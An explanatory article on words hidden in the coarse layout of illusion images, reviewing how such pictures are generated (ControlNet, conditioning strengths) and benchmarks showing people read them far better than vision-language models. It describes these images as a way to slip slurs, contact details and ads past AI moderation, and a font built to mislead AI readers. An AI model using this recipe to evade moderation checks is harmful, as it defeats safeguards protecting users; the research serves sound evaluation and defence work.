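# Words hidden in illusion images that people can read and AI models miss

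## How a picture can hide a word that appears from a distance

Camouflaged text is writing formed by a picture's coarse pattern of light and dark, while the fine detail shows something else, such as a street, a forest or a crowd. Up close, a viewer sees the scene. The word appears when the viewer steps back, squints or looks at a thumbnail. Image generators have made these pictures easy to produce since 2023. People can usually read the word, but vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and answer in text, usually describe the scene and report no text.

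*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a well-known example, a street scene from 2023. Up close, viewers see well-dressed people walking through a busy city street at night, but from across a room, or zoomed out on a screen, they see the word "OBEY". The people's clothes form the letters, and whether a viewer notices the clothes or the word depends on how much fine detail reaches the eye.

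### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how finely an image varies across space. In a pattern of light and dark stripes, one light stripe and one dark stripe make a cycle, and narrower stripes have a higher frequency. Any picture is mathematically a sum of stripe patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. The low frequencies carry the broad shapes, and the high frequencies carry edges and texture. Blurring a picture weakens the high frequencies but not the low ones, so engineers call a blur a low-pass filter.

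Cycles are commonly counted either per image or per degree of visual angle. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The number of cycles per image stays the same whatever the picture's size or the viewer's distance, but the number per degree rises as the viewer walks away, because more of the picture fits into each degree.

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, used this to make pictures that change with distance. They took two photographs, kept only the low frequencies of one and only the high frequencies of the other, and added the results:

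H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the two photographs, each expressed as a sum of stripe patterns. G₁ and G₂ are low-pass filters, and 1 − G₂ keeps what G₂ removes. One hybrid looks like a stern woman at reading distance and an angry man from a few metres away. The picture's size and the cut-off frequencies of the two filters determine the distance at which it switches, so a designer can choose that distance. The cut-offs need a gap between them, for example 16 cycles per image for the far picture and 48 for the near one, because the hybrid looked ambiguous even up close when the filters overlapped too much.

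A viewer at reading distance fails to notice the coarse picture even though its blobs are still there and quite large. Oliva and colleagues attribute this to perceptual grouping, the way people assemble parts of an image into objects. Viewers take the blobs for noise or absorb them into the picture they already see. In one hybrid, the top edge of a coarse elephant runs along the horizon of a finer landscape, so up close the edge looks like part of the horizon and the elephant becomes much less noticeable. In another, a cheetah's face is hard to see at close range because its eyes, mouth and head pose line up with those of a tiger in the fine detail. Schyns and Oliva had found in 1994 that people who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, and people who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one. Neither group realised that the image contained two pictures.

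The 2006 paper also warns that symmetrical or repetitive shapes in the low frequencies form a strong impression that viewers find hard to suppress, even at close range. Bold capitals in a straight row are close to being such shapes, so anyone hiding them has to make each dark patch look like a plausible part of the scene.

### A worked example

Take a picture 800 pixels wide on a screen whose pixels measure 0.25 mm. It shows a wall of leaves, and the leaf texture repeats every 8 pixels. The leaves are lighter and darker in places, so that they form a word in capitals, and the bars of its letter E repeat every 50 pixels. In cycles per image, the letters sit at 16 and the leaves at 100. The number of cycles that fit into one degree of vision is

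cycles per degree = (viewing distance × tan 1°) ÷ (pixels per cycle × pixel size)

At a viewing distance of 50 cm, one degree of visual angle covers about 8.7 mm of screen (500 mm × 0.01746). The leaf texture repeats every 2 mm, which gives 4.4 cycles per degree. The letters repeat every 12.5 mm, which gives 0.7 cycles per degree. At ten times the distance, both frequencies are ten times as high.

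| Pattern | Repeats every | Seen from 50 cm | Seen from 5 m | After eightfold shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 50 pixels | 0.7 cycles per degree | 7 cycles per degree | repeats every 6.25 pixels |
| Leaves | 8 pixels | 4.4 cycles per degree | 44 cycles per degree | would repeat every pixel, so it disappears |

In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the limit of sharp sight by sliding a display on rails towards and away from observers to find the finest pattern they could reliably detect. For black-and-white patterns in the centre of vision, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so this corresponds to 47 cycles per degree. The 20/20 standard corresponds to 30 cycles per degree, and the best individuals reached about 60.

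At 5 m, the leaves are at 44 cycles per degree, just below the average limit and well above the limit for 20/20 vision. In practice they fade at shorter distances than these limits suggest, because the limits apply to high-contrast patterns and foliage seldom has that much contrast. The letters, at 7 cycles per degree, are far below both limits. A person with exactly 20/20 vision would lose the leaves at about 3.5 m and the letters only past 20 m, and between those distances would see only the word.

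Human sight is most sensitive to contrast at roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree. From 50 cm, the leaves fall inside that band and the letters fall below it, so the leaves stand out. From 5 m, the letters are just above the band and the leaves are barely visible. Stepping back therefore makes the word easier to read, both by weakening the texture and by bringing the letters closer to the frequencies people see best.

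Squinting has part of the same effect as moving away from the picture, because it blurs the image that reaches the retina. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten participants pictures with hidden characters and unlimited time, and all ten started squinting and moving away from the screen without being told to.

Shrinking the image file has the same effect as viewing the picture from a distance. Suppose a program shrinks the picture eightfold by replacing each block of 8 × 8 pixels with a single pixel of the block's average brightness. Each block spans one full cycle of the leaf texture, so its light and dark halves average out to grey. A pixel grid can't show a pattern that repeats in less than two pixels, and after shrinking the leaves would need to repeat in one. The letters now repeat every 6.25 pixels, so the thumbnail, which is 100 pixels wide, shows the word without the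 leaves.

Real pictures are more complex than a single repeating texture, and real shrinking methods don't average so neatly, but measurements on real pictures show a similar pattern. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 pictures with hidden text from a working content-moderation system ("MLLM", for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM). They measured how the pictures' energy, meaning the squared strength of the stripe patterns, was divided among frequency bands before and after an eightfold reduction. The share in patterns that repeat in fewer than 8 pixels fell from 0.5% to 0.08%, while the share in the coarsest band, where patterns repeat over more than 32 pixels, rose from 91.3% to 94.3%. The detail that makes a picture look like a street or a portrait at close range accounts for very little of its energy, even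 before shrinking, so the amount of fine detail, measured this way, is a poor guide to how well the picture hides a word.

### How people make them

A hybrid image in the 2006 style needs two existing photographs that line up, or someone has to warp one to match the other. Image generators remove that constraint because they draw the scene around the letters.

The usual starting point is Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits a text prompt. One part of the system turns the prompt into numbers, a second uses those numbers to guide the refining, and a third converts the result into an ordinary image. With a prompt alone, the user decides what the scene contains but has little control over where the light and dark areas fall.

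ControlNet, an add-on from 2023, supplies that second kind of control. Alongside the prompt, the user gives it a conditioning image, which for camouflaged text is a plain black-and-white picture of the word. ControlNet is a trainable copy of part of the generator that sits beside the original and feeds corrections into it. In the form that Qu and colleagues give, with the symbols slightly simplified, the output y of one block of the generator becomes

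y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′))

where x is what enters the block, c is the conditioning image, F(·; Θ) is the original block and F(·; Θ′) is the trained copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers that lead into the copy and out of it. The first term is what the generator would have produced from the prompt alone. The second term pushes the result towards the layout of the conditioning image. Users can scale the second term up or down, and this setting, the conditioning strength, does most of the work in hiding a word well or badly.

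Most research on camouflaged text uses QR Code Monster, a ControlNet that a group called Monster Labs released in 2023 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was made to turn QR codes into pictures that phones can still scan. A scanner checks only whether each small square of the code is light or dark, so the tool has to keep the brightness of each region close to the conditioning image while the prompt decides the texture. Replacing the code with a word produces camouflaged text. When this works, the generator tends to turn a dark stroke into something that belongs in the scene, such as a coat or a shadow.

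Raising the strength setting makes the letters easier to read but the scene less natural. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, used strengths between 1.2 and 1.4 for their test pictures, because people could not make out the hidden content below 1.2 and the pictures had unnatural artefacts above 1.4. Qu and colleagues, who embedded slurs and hate symbols to test moderation systems, used 0.9 for words and 1.1 for symbols. They found the largest share of pictures whose hidden content was subtle but recoverable between 0.8 and 1.0.

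These two ranges don't overlap, and I don't expect anyone to find a universal number. Part of the difference probably comes from what counted as legible. The three annotators who judged the second set were on the research team, knew the list of possible messages, and looked again at blurred and shrunken versions of any picture in which they first saw nothing. Weaker lettering can pass such a generous test.

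The same annotations give a rough idea of how reliable the recipe is. Qu and colleagues generated one picture for each combination of 23 words and phrases with 30 scene prompts, 690 in all, without hand-picking the results. In 356 of them, about half, the recipe worked as intended, and annotators found the hidden text only by blurring the picture or zooming out. In 248 the text was poorly camouflaged and they saw it straight away, and in the remaining 86 it was incomplete or unrecognisable. Tu and colleagues, who used QR Code Monster, discarded 5.5% of their whole collection, and in every discarded picture the generator had destroyed the structure of the characters.

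These failures matter when comparing people with models, because a picture can't test reading if the generator has destroyed the word. Peng and colleagues generated the same 200 scenes at five strengths to see where this happens, and at 0.5 the strokes were largely gone. Because the researchers keep the conditioning image, they also know exactly which pixels belong to a letter. With a photograph of a street sign, a person or a program would have to mark the text.

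Tu and colleagues also hid characters without a generator. They made pictures from noise patterns, such as stripes, dots or random grey speckle, and slightly changed the stripe width, dot size or grey level inside the characters' outlines. Two-layer lettering applies the hybrid principle to text. The "private font" of Oliva and colleagues put readable letters in the fine detail and a text-like texture in the coarse layer, so that a person could read the screen from less than a metre away but not from two metres.

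### What a vision-language model receives

A VLM receives a picture as a grid of pixel values, with no viewing distance, and processes the grid in several steps before it answers.

A preprocessor first resizes the picture to dimensions the model accepts. The software then cuts the picture into small square patches, and the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the other patches. Many VLMs use an encoder from the CLIP family, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. Some models then merge neighbouring patches. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, go to the language model with the user's question. The language model writes its answer from these inputs, without receiving the pixels.

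Qwen3.5-9B, the openly available model that Peng and colleagues studied most closely, merges patches in groups of 2 × 2, so each visual token covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The model first enlarges any picture with fewer than 65,536 pixels, the area of a 256 × 256 square, to that total.

At 800 × 800 pixels, the wall of leaves from the worked example becomes 25 × 25, or 625, visual tokens. Each token covers four full cycles of leaf texture but only about two-thirds of a cycle of lettering, so on its own it shows clear foliage that is slightly darker or lighter. The letter is visible only in the differences between tokens across a wide area. The encoder shares information between patches, so the word could in principle be read, but the model has to assemble it from many patches that each clearly show leaves.

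Shrinking the picture eightfold before giving it to the model produces a 100 × 100 thumbnail. This is below the minimum size, so the preprocessor enlarges it to 256 × 256, which adds pixels but no detail. The model gets 64 tokens, each covering two full cycles of the lettering and none of the leaf texture. For a person, shrinking the picture has much the same effect as stepping back. For the model, it changes both the amount of fine texture and the number of tokens, so experiments that try to explain the models' failures have to separate the two effects.

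The reading gap is the difference between how often people and models correctly read the same text in the same image. It depends on conditions such as whether the person may step back and whether the model gets the original file or a reduced copy, so a figure for the gap means little without those conditions. People read camouflaged text better than models do. They read nearly all of the hidden strings in the moderation pictures, while the leading models read few.

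The definition also allows the reverse case, in which a model can read text that a person misses. A model receives an image's pixel values regardless of how bright the screen is or whether the text is large enough to read comfortably. At an ordinary distance, a person can miss pale grey letters on white, or letters a few pixels high, that are fully present in the model's input. Someone two metres from a screen can't read text in the private font, but viewing distance doesn't affect a model that has the screenshot.

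## How far people outread models on these images

In the two most recent benchmarks, people read nearly all of the camouflaged text and general-purpose models read very little of it. On generated scenes with hidden characters, people got 99% right and six leading models got between 3.3% and 5.2%. On pictures from a working moderation system, people scored 98.6 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The gap is smaller in older results, and on one set of pictures a trained model beat people. The human scores come from small groups tested under conditions that differ between benchmarks.

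### Hidden objects and short strings

*Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, December 2024) is an early comparison of people and models. It used ControlNet to hide handwritten digits, items of clothing, animals, or strings of three to five characters in generated scenes. For digits, clothing and animals, the task was to choose from ten classes. Models could also answer "No illusion", which was correct for scenes with nothing hidden in them, so random guessing would score about 9%.

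The models answered the full test sets of 1,100 to 1,267 pictures. For each dataset, three people from a pool of four annotators aged 22 to 24 labelled a random tenth of the pictures. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The last column shows results for a CLIP model that the researchers trained further on more than 3,000 pictures of the same kind.

| Hidden content | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | CLIP with extra training |
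|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.7 | 37.5 | 21.8 | 91.8 |
| Clothing | 74.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 83.9 |
| Animals | 93.0 | 34.9 | 25.3 | 94.4 |

The general-purpose models were far behind people on all three. The trained CLIP model beat people by nine points on clothing and by one or two pictures out of 110 on animals.

The clothing result has little to do with camouflage. The same trained model scored 84.2% on the plain clothing pictures, only 0.3 points more than on the camouflaged ones, so nearly all of its remaining errors come from the similarity of the categories. T-shirts, shirts, pullovers and coats are separate answers, but their outlines are much alike. The model learned the dataset's distinctions from thousands of labelled examples, while the annotators, who were given the class names, scored between 70% and 81% individually.

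Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, later reached 85.5% on clothing and 97.6% on animals with a system that compares several filtered versions of each picture. The human scores they used came from the same three annotators per dataset, so the claim that machines beat people here still relies on one small sample. Both systems that outscored the annotators also choose from a short list of known answers, which is much easier than transcribing unknown text.

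The character strings are closer to the camouflaged text that people encounter in everyday life. People misread about a third of them (a word error rate of 31.9%), while GPT-4o and Gemini misread about nine in ten. Some of the difficulty came from the strings themselves, since GPT-4o misread 22% of them even on a plain background.

Peng and colleagues ran newer models on these strings in 2026 and found word error rates of 119.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 166.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 190.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. A different prompt or scoring script could explain why these models look worse than GPT-4o did, so the figures are poor evidence of a decline, but they show that two years of progress had not closed the gap between people and models.

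### Scoring a transcription

Exact match gives credit only when the answer equals the hidden text. ANLS, short for average normalized Levenshtein similarity, gives partial credit for near misses. For one piece of text the score is

score = 1 − d/L if d/L is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the answer into the correct text, and L is the length of the longer of the two. The benchmark's figure is the average over all pictures, multiplied by 100. Suppose that three pictures each hide the word LIGHTHOUSE, which has ten letters.

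| Answer | Edits needed | Exact match | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGHTHOUSE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| LIGHTHORSE | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| NIGHT | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 33.3 | 63.3 |

The same reader scores 63 under ANLS and 33 under the other rule. ANLS is never the stricter rule, so harsh marking can't explain a low ANLS score. The 0.5 cut-off in ANLS stops answers from earning points for a few letters that match by chance.

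HC-Bench, a set of pictures that Li and colleagues published in 2025, scores text answers by exact match, and people check the answers. IlluChar, which Tu and colleagues published in March 2026, uses a rule close to exact match. An answer is wrong if it lacks the hidden characters, and right if it contains them and they form a string of at least three characters that is unlikely to appear by chance. GPT-4o judges the remaining cases. Tu and colleagues checked 1,000 of these verdicts by hand and found five errors.

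SquintBench, Peng and colleagues' collection of 1,076 moderation pictures, uses ANLS to score transcriptions. Many of the pictures contain several pieces of text, so the scoring first pairs each transcribed piece with its counterpart, and the order in which a model lists them doesn't affect its score.

### Words in generated scenes

HC-Bench has 112 pictures, and 56 of them hide text: 28 Latin-script words and 28 in Chinese or other scripts. Half of the words are common, such as "dog", and half are rare, such as "saccharine". Li and colleagues asked eleven models directly about each picture. Nine read none of the 56 texts, and two versions of Qwen2-VL read one each. When a model failed, the researchers named the hidden text and asked whether it was in the image. Even then, the best model got three of 56.

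Later models have done no better on the original pictures. Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read three pictures and GPT-6 Astra read one. Chen and Soydaner found that the small Qwen2-VL-2B also read three. With so few pictures, each counts for 1.8 percentage points, and the differences between these models are not meaningful.

Li and colleagues didn't measure how well people read the pictures in HC-Bench, though it is often cited as evidence of a gap between people and models. They chose a conditioning strength at which people could perceive the hidden content, and they had people grade the models' answers. Peng and colleagues later asked two readers to try separately, with squinting allowed. The two recovered an average of 20 of the 56 texts (35.7%).

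On that evidence, people lead models by about 30 points, but most of the pictures are poor tests of the gap. It is also easier to notice hidden text than to spell it out, especially when the word is rare or the script unfamiliar. Two readers are too few to establish how legible the images are, and Peng and colleagues decline to use the two readers' results as a measure of human reading.

IlluChar is much larger and has a proper human comparison, with ten participants. Its pictures are 1,000 pixels square and hide digits, English letters and words, or common Chinese characters. There are 1,053 realistic scenes on three themes (traditional Chinese architecture, a cyberpunk city and a winter valley) and 2,560 noise textures of the kinds described earlier. Another 512 pictures show the same characters in plain black on white, to check that the models can read them at all. The table gives the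 percentage of correct answers.

| Reader | Plain characters | Realistic scenes | Noise textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 25.8 |
| GLM-4.5V | 95.3 | 4.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 4.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.2 | 3.8 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 9.3 |

The scores on plain characters show that the models didn't fail simply because they don't know the characters. A lack of instructions doesn't explain the failures either, since the prompt stated that the picture contained a hidden character, word or number and asked what it was. A longer prompt that told the models to imagine squinting or viewing the picture from afar raised scores on the scenes by at most 1.7 points.

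Character size greatly affected how well models read the images but made almost no difference to people. On the noise textures, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4% of small characters (at most 150 pixels across) but only 1.7% of large ones (at least 600 pixels), and GLM-4.5V showed the same pattern. Two-thirds of the realistic scenes contain large characters, so the averages in the table are weighted towards the size that models read worst. Correcting for this would still leave models far behind people, since the best model score on small characters in scenes was 13.3%.

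Characters also seem to be harder for models than hidden objects. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 34.0% of the hidden animals from the 2024 benchmark but only 4.8% of single large characters in similar scenes. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the fine structural differences between characters, such as a 6 and an 8. An animal's outline can lose much of its detail and still be recognisable. This helps explain why the gap between people and models looks wider in tests of text than it did in 2024.

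### Pictures from a moderation system

SquintBench, from October 2026, uses pictures that people had posted, typically as profile photos, whereas the other benchmarks use pictures that researchers generated. The SquintBench pictures have web domains, contact details and advertising slogans worked into their coarse layout. All but 41 of the 1,076 pictures mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, in roughly equal numbers overall. The task is to transcribe all the text that a person would see, hidden or not. Six people transcribed the whole set and scored 98.6.

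The table gives ANLS on the original pictures. The two script columns cover only the 1,035 mixed pictures, with separate scores for the Chinese characters and the Latin letters.

| Reader | All text | Chinese characters | Latin letters | Pictures with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 24.3 | 33.5 | |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 744 |
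| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 816 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 7.9 | 20.9 | 947 |

The small Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than the far larger commercial models, but its lead comes from the Chinese characters. On Latin letters it ties with Claude Opus 5. The ranking therefore reflects the languages in the set as well as skill at finding hidden text. People still outread the models on Latin letters alone, where no off-the-shelf model got more than about a third of the available marks.

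Claude Opus 5's average score of 22.3 reflects zeros on 69% of the pictures and an average of about 72 on the rest. Some of that credit may come from ordinary lettering, because the correct transcriptions include both visible and hidden text and the benchmark doesn't score them separately. If so, the models read even less of the hidden text than their scores suggest.

The models also scored zero for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty answer on 437 pictures and a wrong transcription on 307, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures were split similarly. GPT-6 Astra gave only 19 empty answers, but on 561 pictures, more than half of the set, it replied that it could not read the text or could not view the image. Claude and Gemini gave no such replies on the original pictures.

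These replies count as failures, which is right for a moderation system, though such a reply could at least prompt a human check. They are weaker evidence about perception, since they may reflect caution or a problem with the input. Excluding those 561 pictures raises GPT-6 Astra's average to about 17 on the remaining 515, close to Gemini's. The adjusted figure is no fairer than the original, because those 515 may be the easier ones. But it makes GPT-6 Astra's last place look much less certain than the gap between people and all the models.

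### What the human scores rest on

| Benchmark | Readers | Pictures | Time and viewing distance | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory VQA | 3 per dataset | a 10% sample | not stated | the content that the researchers hid |
| HC-Bench | none originally, 2 later | 56 | squinting allowed | the text that the researchers hid |
| IlluChar | 10 | number per person not stated | no time limit, free to squint and move back | the characters that the researchers hid |
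| SquintBench | 6 | all 1,076 | not stated | transcriptions by people |

None of these groups is a sample of the public. Most are a handful of recruits who, unlike people scrolling through a feed, had agreed to look for hidden text. Only Tu and colleagues measured how much that matters, using IlluChar. They showed the pictures to the same ten participants for one second each, which left little time to squint or lean back, and accuracy fell to 60.0%.

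That is still far above the models' scores on realistic scenes, but well below 99%. It may also overstate people's ability, because the participants had already taken the untimed test and Tu and colleagues don't say whether the timed pictures were new to them. The near-perfect scores are best understood as what people can read when they know there is something to find and have no time limit.

The gap between people and models also depends on the choice of pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about visual tasks that people find easy, proposes that a benchmark should establish, independently of how models perform, whether people can solve its tasks. The benchmarks for camouflaged text follow this principle to different degrees.

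After each answer, Rostamkhani and colleagues showed the annotators the true label and asked whether they could now see it. This separates pictures that are merely hard from those in which the generator destroyed the content.

Tu and colleagues discarded 5.5% of their pictures as unreadable. All of these were realistic scenes, so they removed roughly 200 to 250 scenes and kept 1,053. If people had failed on every removed picture, their score on scenes would drop from 99% to a little over 80%. The filtering could therefore explain part of the near-perfect human score, but only a small part of the gap of more than 90 points between people and models.

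SquintBench departs furthest from the principle. Peng and colleagues describe its pictures as real failures from a deployed system, where people could read the text but the reviewing model reported none. They don't name that model or give the rule for including a picture. Selecting pictures that one model failed on automatically lowers that model's score, and it lowers other models' scores to the extent that they share its weaknesses. SquintBench therefore can't show what fraction of all hidden text a model misses, because text that the reviewing model caught would be missing from the set.

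Selection also raises the human score, because the people who made these pictures wanted customers to be able to read them. In addition, the correct answers are human transcriptions that several annotators checked. A string that nobody could make out would be absent from the answer key, so no reader would lose marks for missing it. The 98.6 therefore measures how far people agree with one another, and the paper does not specify whether the six participants also helped to write the key.

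In the generated benchmarks, the researchers know what they hid, so the human score is a true accuracy. IlluChar is one of these benchmarks, and it shows much the same gap as SquintBench. This is the best reason to think that SquintBench's selection isn't producing the result. Tu and colleagues did pick backgrounds that gave strong illusions, but they removed individual pictures only when the characters were unrecognisable.

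### Which models, and with what help

None of the four benchmark papers describes giving the models a tool to crop, blur or shrink a picture. The main scores measure a model's answer to one fixed picture, whereas IlluChar's participants could squint and change their viewing distance as often as they liked. An AI agent that can run code could in principle make its own thumbnail, but these scores don't show how often one would.

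Information about reasoning, the intermediate steps some models write before answering, is incomplete. HC-Bench tested o4-mini, a reasoning model, and the "thinking" versions of Kimi-VL and Doubao, and all three scored zero on the hidden text. The Qwen3-VL-235B that scored 24.4 on SquintBench was also a thinking version. Tu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues don't report reasoning settings for the commercial models. Higher settings might have produced somewhat better scores, but the HC-Bench results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

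The newest models in the comparison are Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't cover later releases such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may not have the same weakness to the same degree. The scores also don't carry over to related tasks such as DecoyBench, from *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), which overlays two texts in each of 300 images, so a model can read one correctly and still miss the other.

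*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a broader test that gives some idea of how newer models handle simple visual questions. It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers.

One sample question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The relevant detail is in plain view in both. A model could answer every such question and still report no text in a picture whose shadows spell a word, so the exam's overall scores don't measure how far people outread models on hidden words.

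## The explanation that fine texture drowns out the letters

Blurring or shrinking a camouflaged picture often lets a model read a word that it missed in the original. The simplest explanation is that the model can recognise the letters, but the fine detail of the leaves, coats or brickwork that form them dominates what it takes from the image. Several experiments support this, most firmly for openly available models, whose inputs researchers can control in detail. Texture is probably not the only obstacle, though, because models often still miss very large letters after the texture has gone.

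### High-frequency attention bias

Tu and colleagues named the effect high-frequency attention bias in March 2026. Attention is the step in which a model weights each token, setting how much it contributes to the result. They claim that fine background texture attracts weight needed to read the coarse letters.

They first measured where the detail in their pictures comes from. They split each picture into stripe patterns and added up the energy at each frequency:

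E(r) = sum of |F(u, v)|² over all patterns with r ≤ √(u² + v²) < r + 1

F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern that completes u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it, and r is the pattern's overall frequency in cycles per image. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a pattern with r = 100 repeats every 10 pixels and one with r = 500 repeats every 2 pixels. The camouflaged pictures had much more energy between 300 and 400 cycles, and above 500, than the same characters in plain black on white. This is expected because nearly any photograph has more fine detail than black letters on a white page. The spectrum shows that the backgrounds add fine detail, but it doesn't show that this detail causes the failures.

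The second experiment tests the cause more directly. Tu and colleagues ran the pictures through a CLIP encoder, mapped how strongly it attended to each region, and measured how much of the top 20% of regions lay on the characters. Nearly all of that area did when the characters were plain, but only 59.6% did when they were camouflaged. When they removed the high frequencies step by step and kept the low ones, the share rose to 73.7%. Only the fine detail had changed, so it must have been drawing some attention away from the letters.

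The shift is smaller than the effect's name might suggest. More than half of the strongest attention was on the letters before any filtering, and the models still couldn't read them. Tu and colleagues don't say what share would fall on the letters by chance, which could be large when one character spans 600 of a picture's 1,000 pixels.

It is still unclear why a model would favour fine detail, but one plausible reason is how models learn to read. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained models of three designs on the same data. In the most common design, the one described earlier, the image representations shifted towards higher frequencies through the early and middle layers, most of all on documents and charts. Filtering out the highest frequencies lowered scores on text and charts more than on general questions.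 Ordinary writing consists of thin, sharp strokes, so learning to read it probably strengthens a model's reliance on fine detail. This evidence is only loosely related to camouflaged text, because these frequencies describe variation between visual tokens, and much of a picture's texture lies within a single token.

If a model's preference for fine texture comes from its vision encoder, prompting can't remove it. In *HAFI-VLM*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how three encoders divide their output among frequency bands. Each encoder had its own profile, which stayed nearly the same across very different kinds of image and barely changed after further training on a text-reading task. A standard encoder receives only the picture, so it produces the same tokens whatever the question is. This may be why asking models to imagine squinting helped so little on IlluChar. The results support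 the idea that encoders are inflexible, but not that they favour texture, because Cui and colleagues mainly studied the opposite weakness, missed fine detail.

### Two texts in one picture

DecoyBench, the benchmark from *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (September 2026), is the cleanest test of whether fine detail hides coarse letters, because both layers are text and the researchers know the exact wording of each. Its 300 images use Decoy Font, a typeface designed to mislead AI models while people read the real message. Thin, sharp outlines spell one text, and soft shading in the same positions spells another with the same number of words and letters. In one image, the outlines spell SORRY ROBOT and the shading spells HAPPY HUMAN.

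Ten people read the images, two per image, with no limit on time or viewing distance. The six models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. They received either a plain request to transcribe all text or a guided prompt that described both layers. The table gives the percentage of texts transcribed exactly, with the range across the six models.

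| Reader | Outlined text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 pixels | Outlined text, 64 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Models, plain request | 80.3–98.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7–100 |
| Models, guided prompt | 94.0–99.7 | 0.0–1.0 | 0.0 | 95.0–100 |

At 512 pixels, people read both texts, while no model read more than 1% of the shaded ones. At 64 pixels the outlines disappeared, and the models read the shaded texts about as well as people did.

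The models know the letter shapes, because they read the same soft letters once the picture was smaller. Shrinking a picture can't add information, so the 512-pixel file already contained everything they needed.

Poor instructions can't explain the failure either. The guided prompt told the models that the shading at each position contained a second letter, and asked them to ignore the outlines as if the image were blurred. Some models then gave a second text, but most of these were unrelated to the shaded one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 1.09 texts per image to 1.99, yet none of its shaded transcriptions was right. In some cases a model got a few letters right and filled in the rest with likely ones, so a weak signal was getting through.

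DecoyBench provides less decisive evidence about which feature of the larger picture causes models to fail. Shrinking the picture removes the outlines, but it also leaves fewer pixels and, in many models, fewer visual tokens. The researchers didn't test the layers separately, so it's unclear whether models could read the shaded text on its own at 512 pixels. If they could, the outlines would be the cause, and if not, the size of the picture would be. The fine layer is also a legible phrase that a model can return as a complete answer, whereas a street scene contains no competing text. The benchmark covers one style of lettering, in English, at two sizes.

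### Too many near-identical tokens

Li and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2025, when they published HC-Bench. They argue that a large picture produces so many nearly identical visual tokens that the letters are lost among them. In the wall of leaves, the small differences in brightness that form the word would be spread thinly across 625 tokens.

They measured redundancy with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way:

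cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Tokens counted as repeats when their similarity was above 0.95. Pictures of 512 to 1,440 pixels had about 1,000 repeated tokens, and the same pictures shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels had about 10. Shrinking also raised the eleven models' scores on hidden text from almost zero to between 91% and 100%.

Most of that fall in repeats comes from having fewer tokens. An encoder that cuts a 128-pixel square into 14-pixel patches gets only 81 tokens, so there can't be 1,000 repeats. The proportion of tokens that repeat would be more informative than the number.

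The hidden-text score of LLaVA-1.5, one of the eleven models, rose from 0 to 91% after the pictures were shrunk. A fall in the number of tokens can't be the reason. In its standard form, the model resizes every picture to the 336 × 336 pixels that Cui and colleagues list for its encoder, so it gets 576 tokens however small the file is.

The 91% score should be treated with caution because Li and colleagues' results for shrunken pictures don't separate out the successes that came only from the follow-up question, which named the hidden text. When Peng and colleagues later gave five models reduced copies of the same 56 pictures, the models scored between 9% and 34%.

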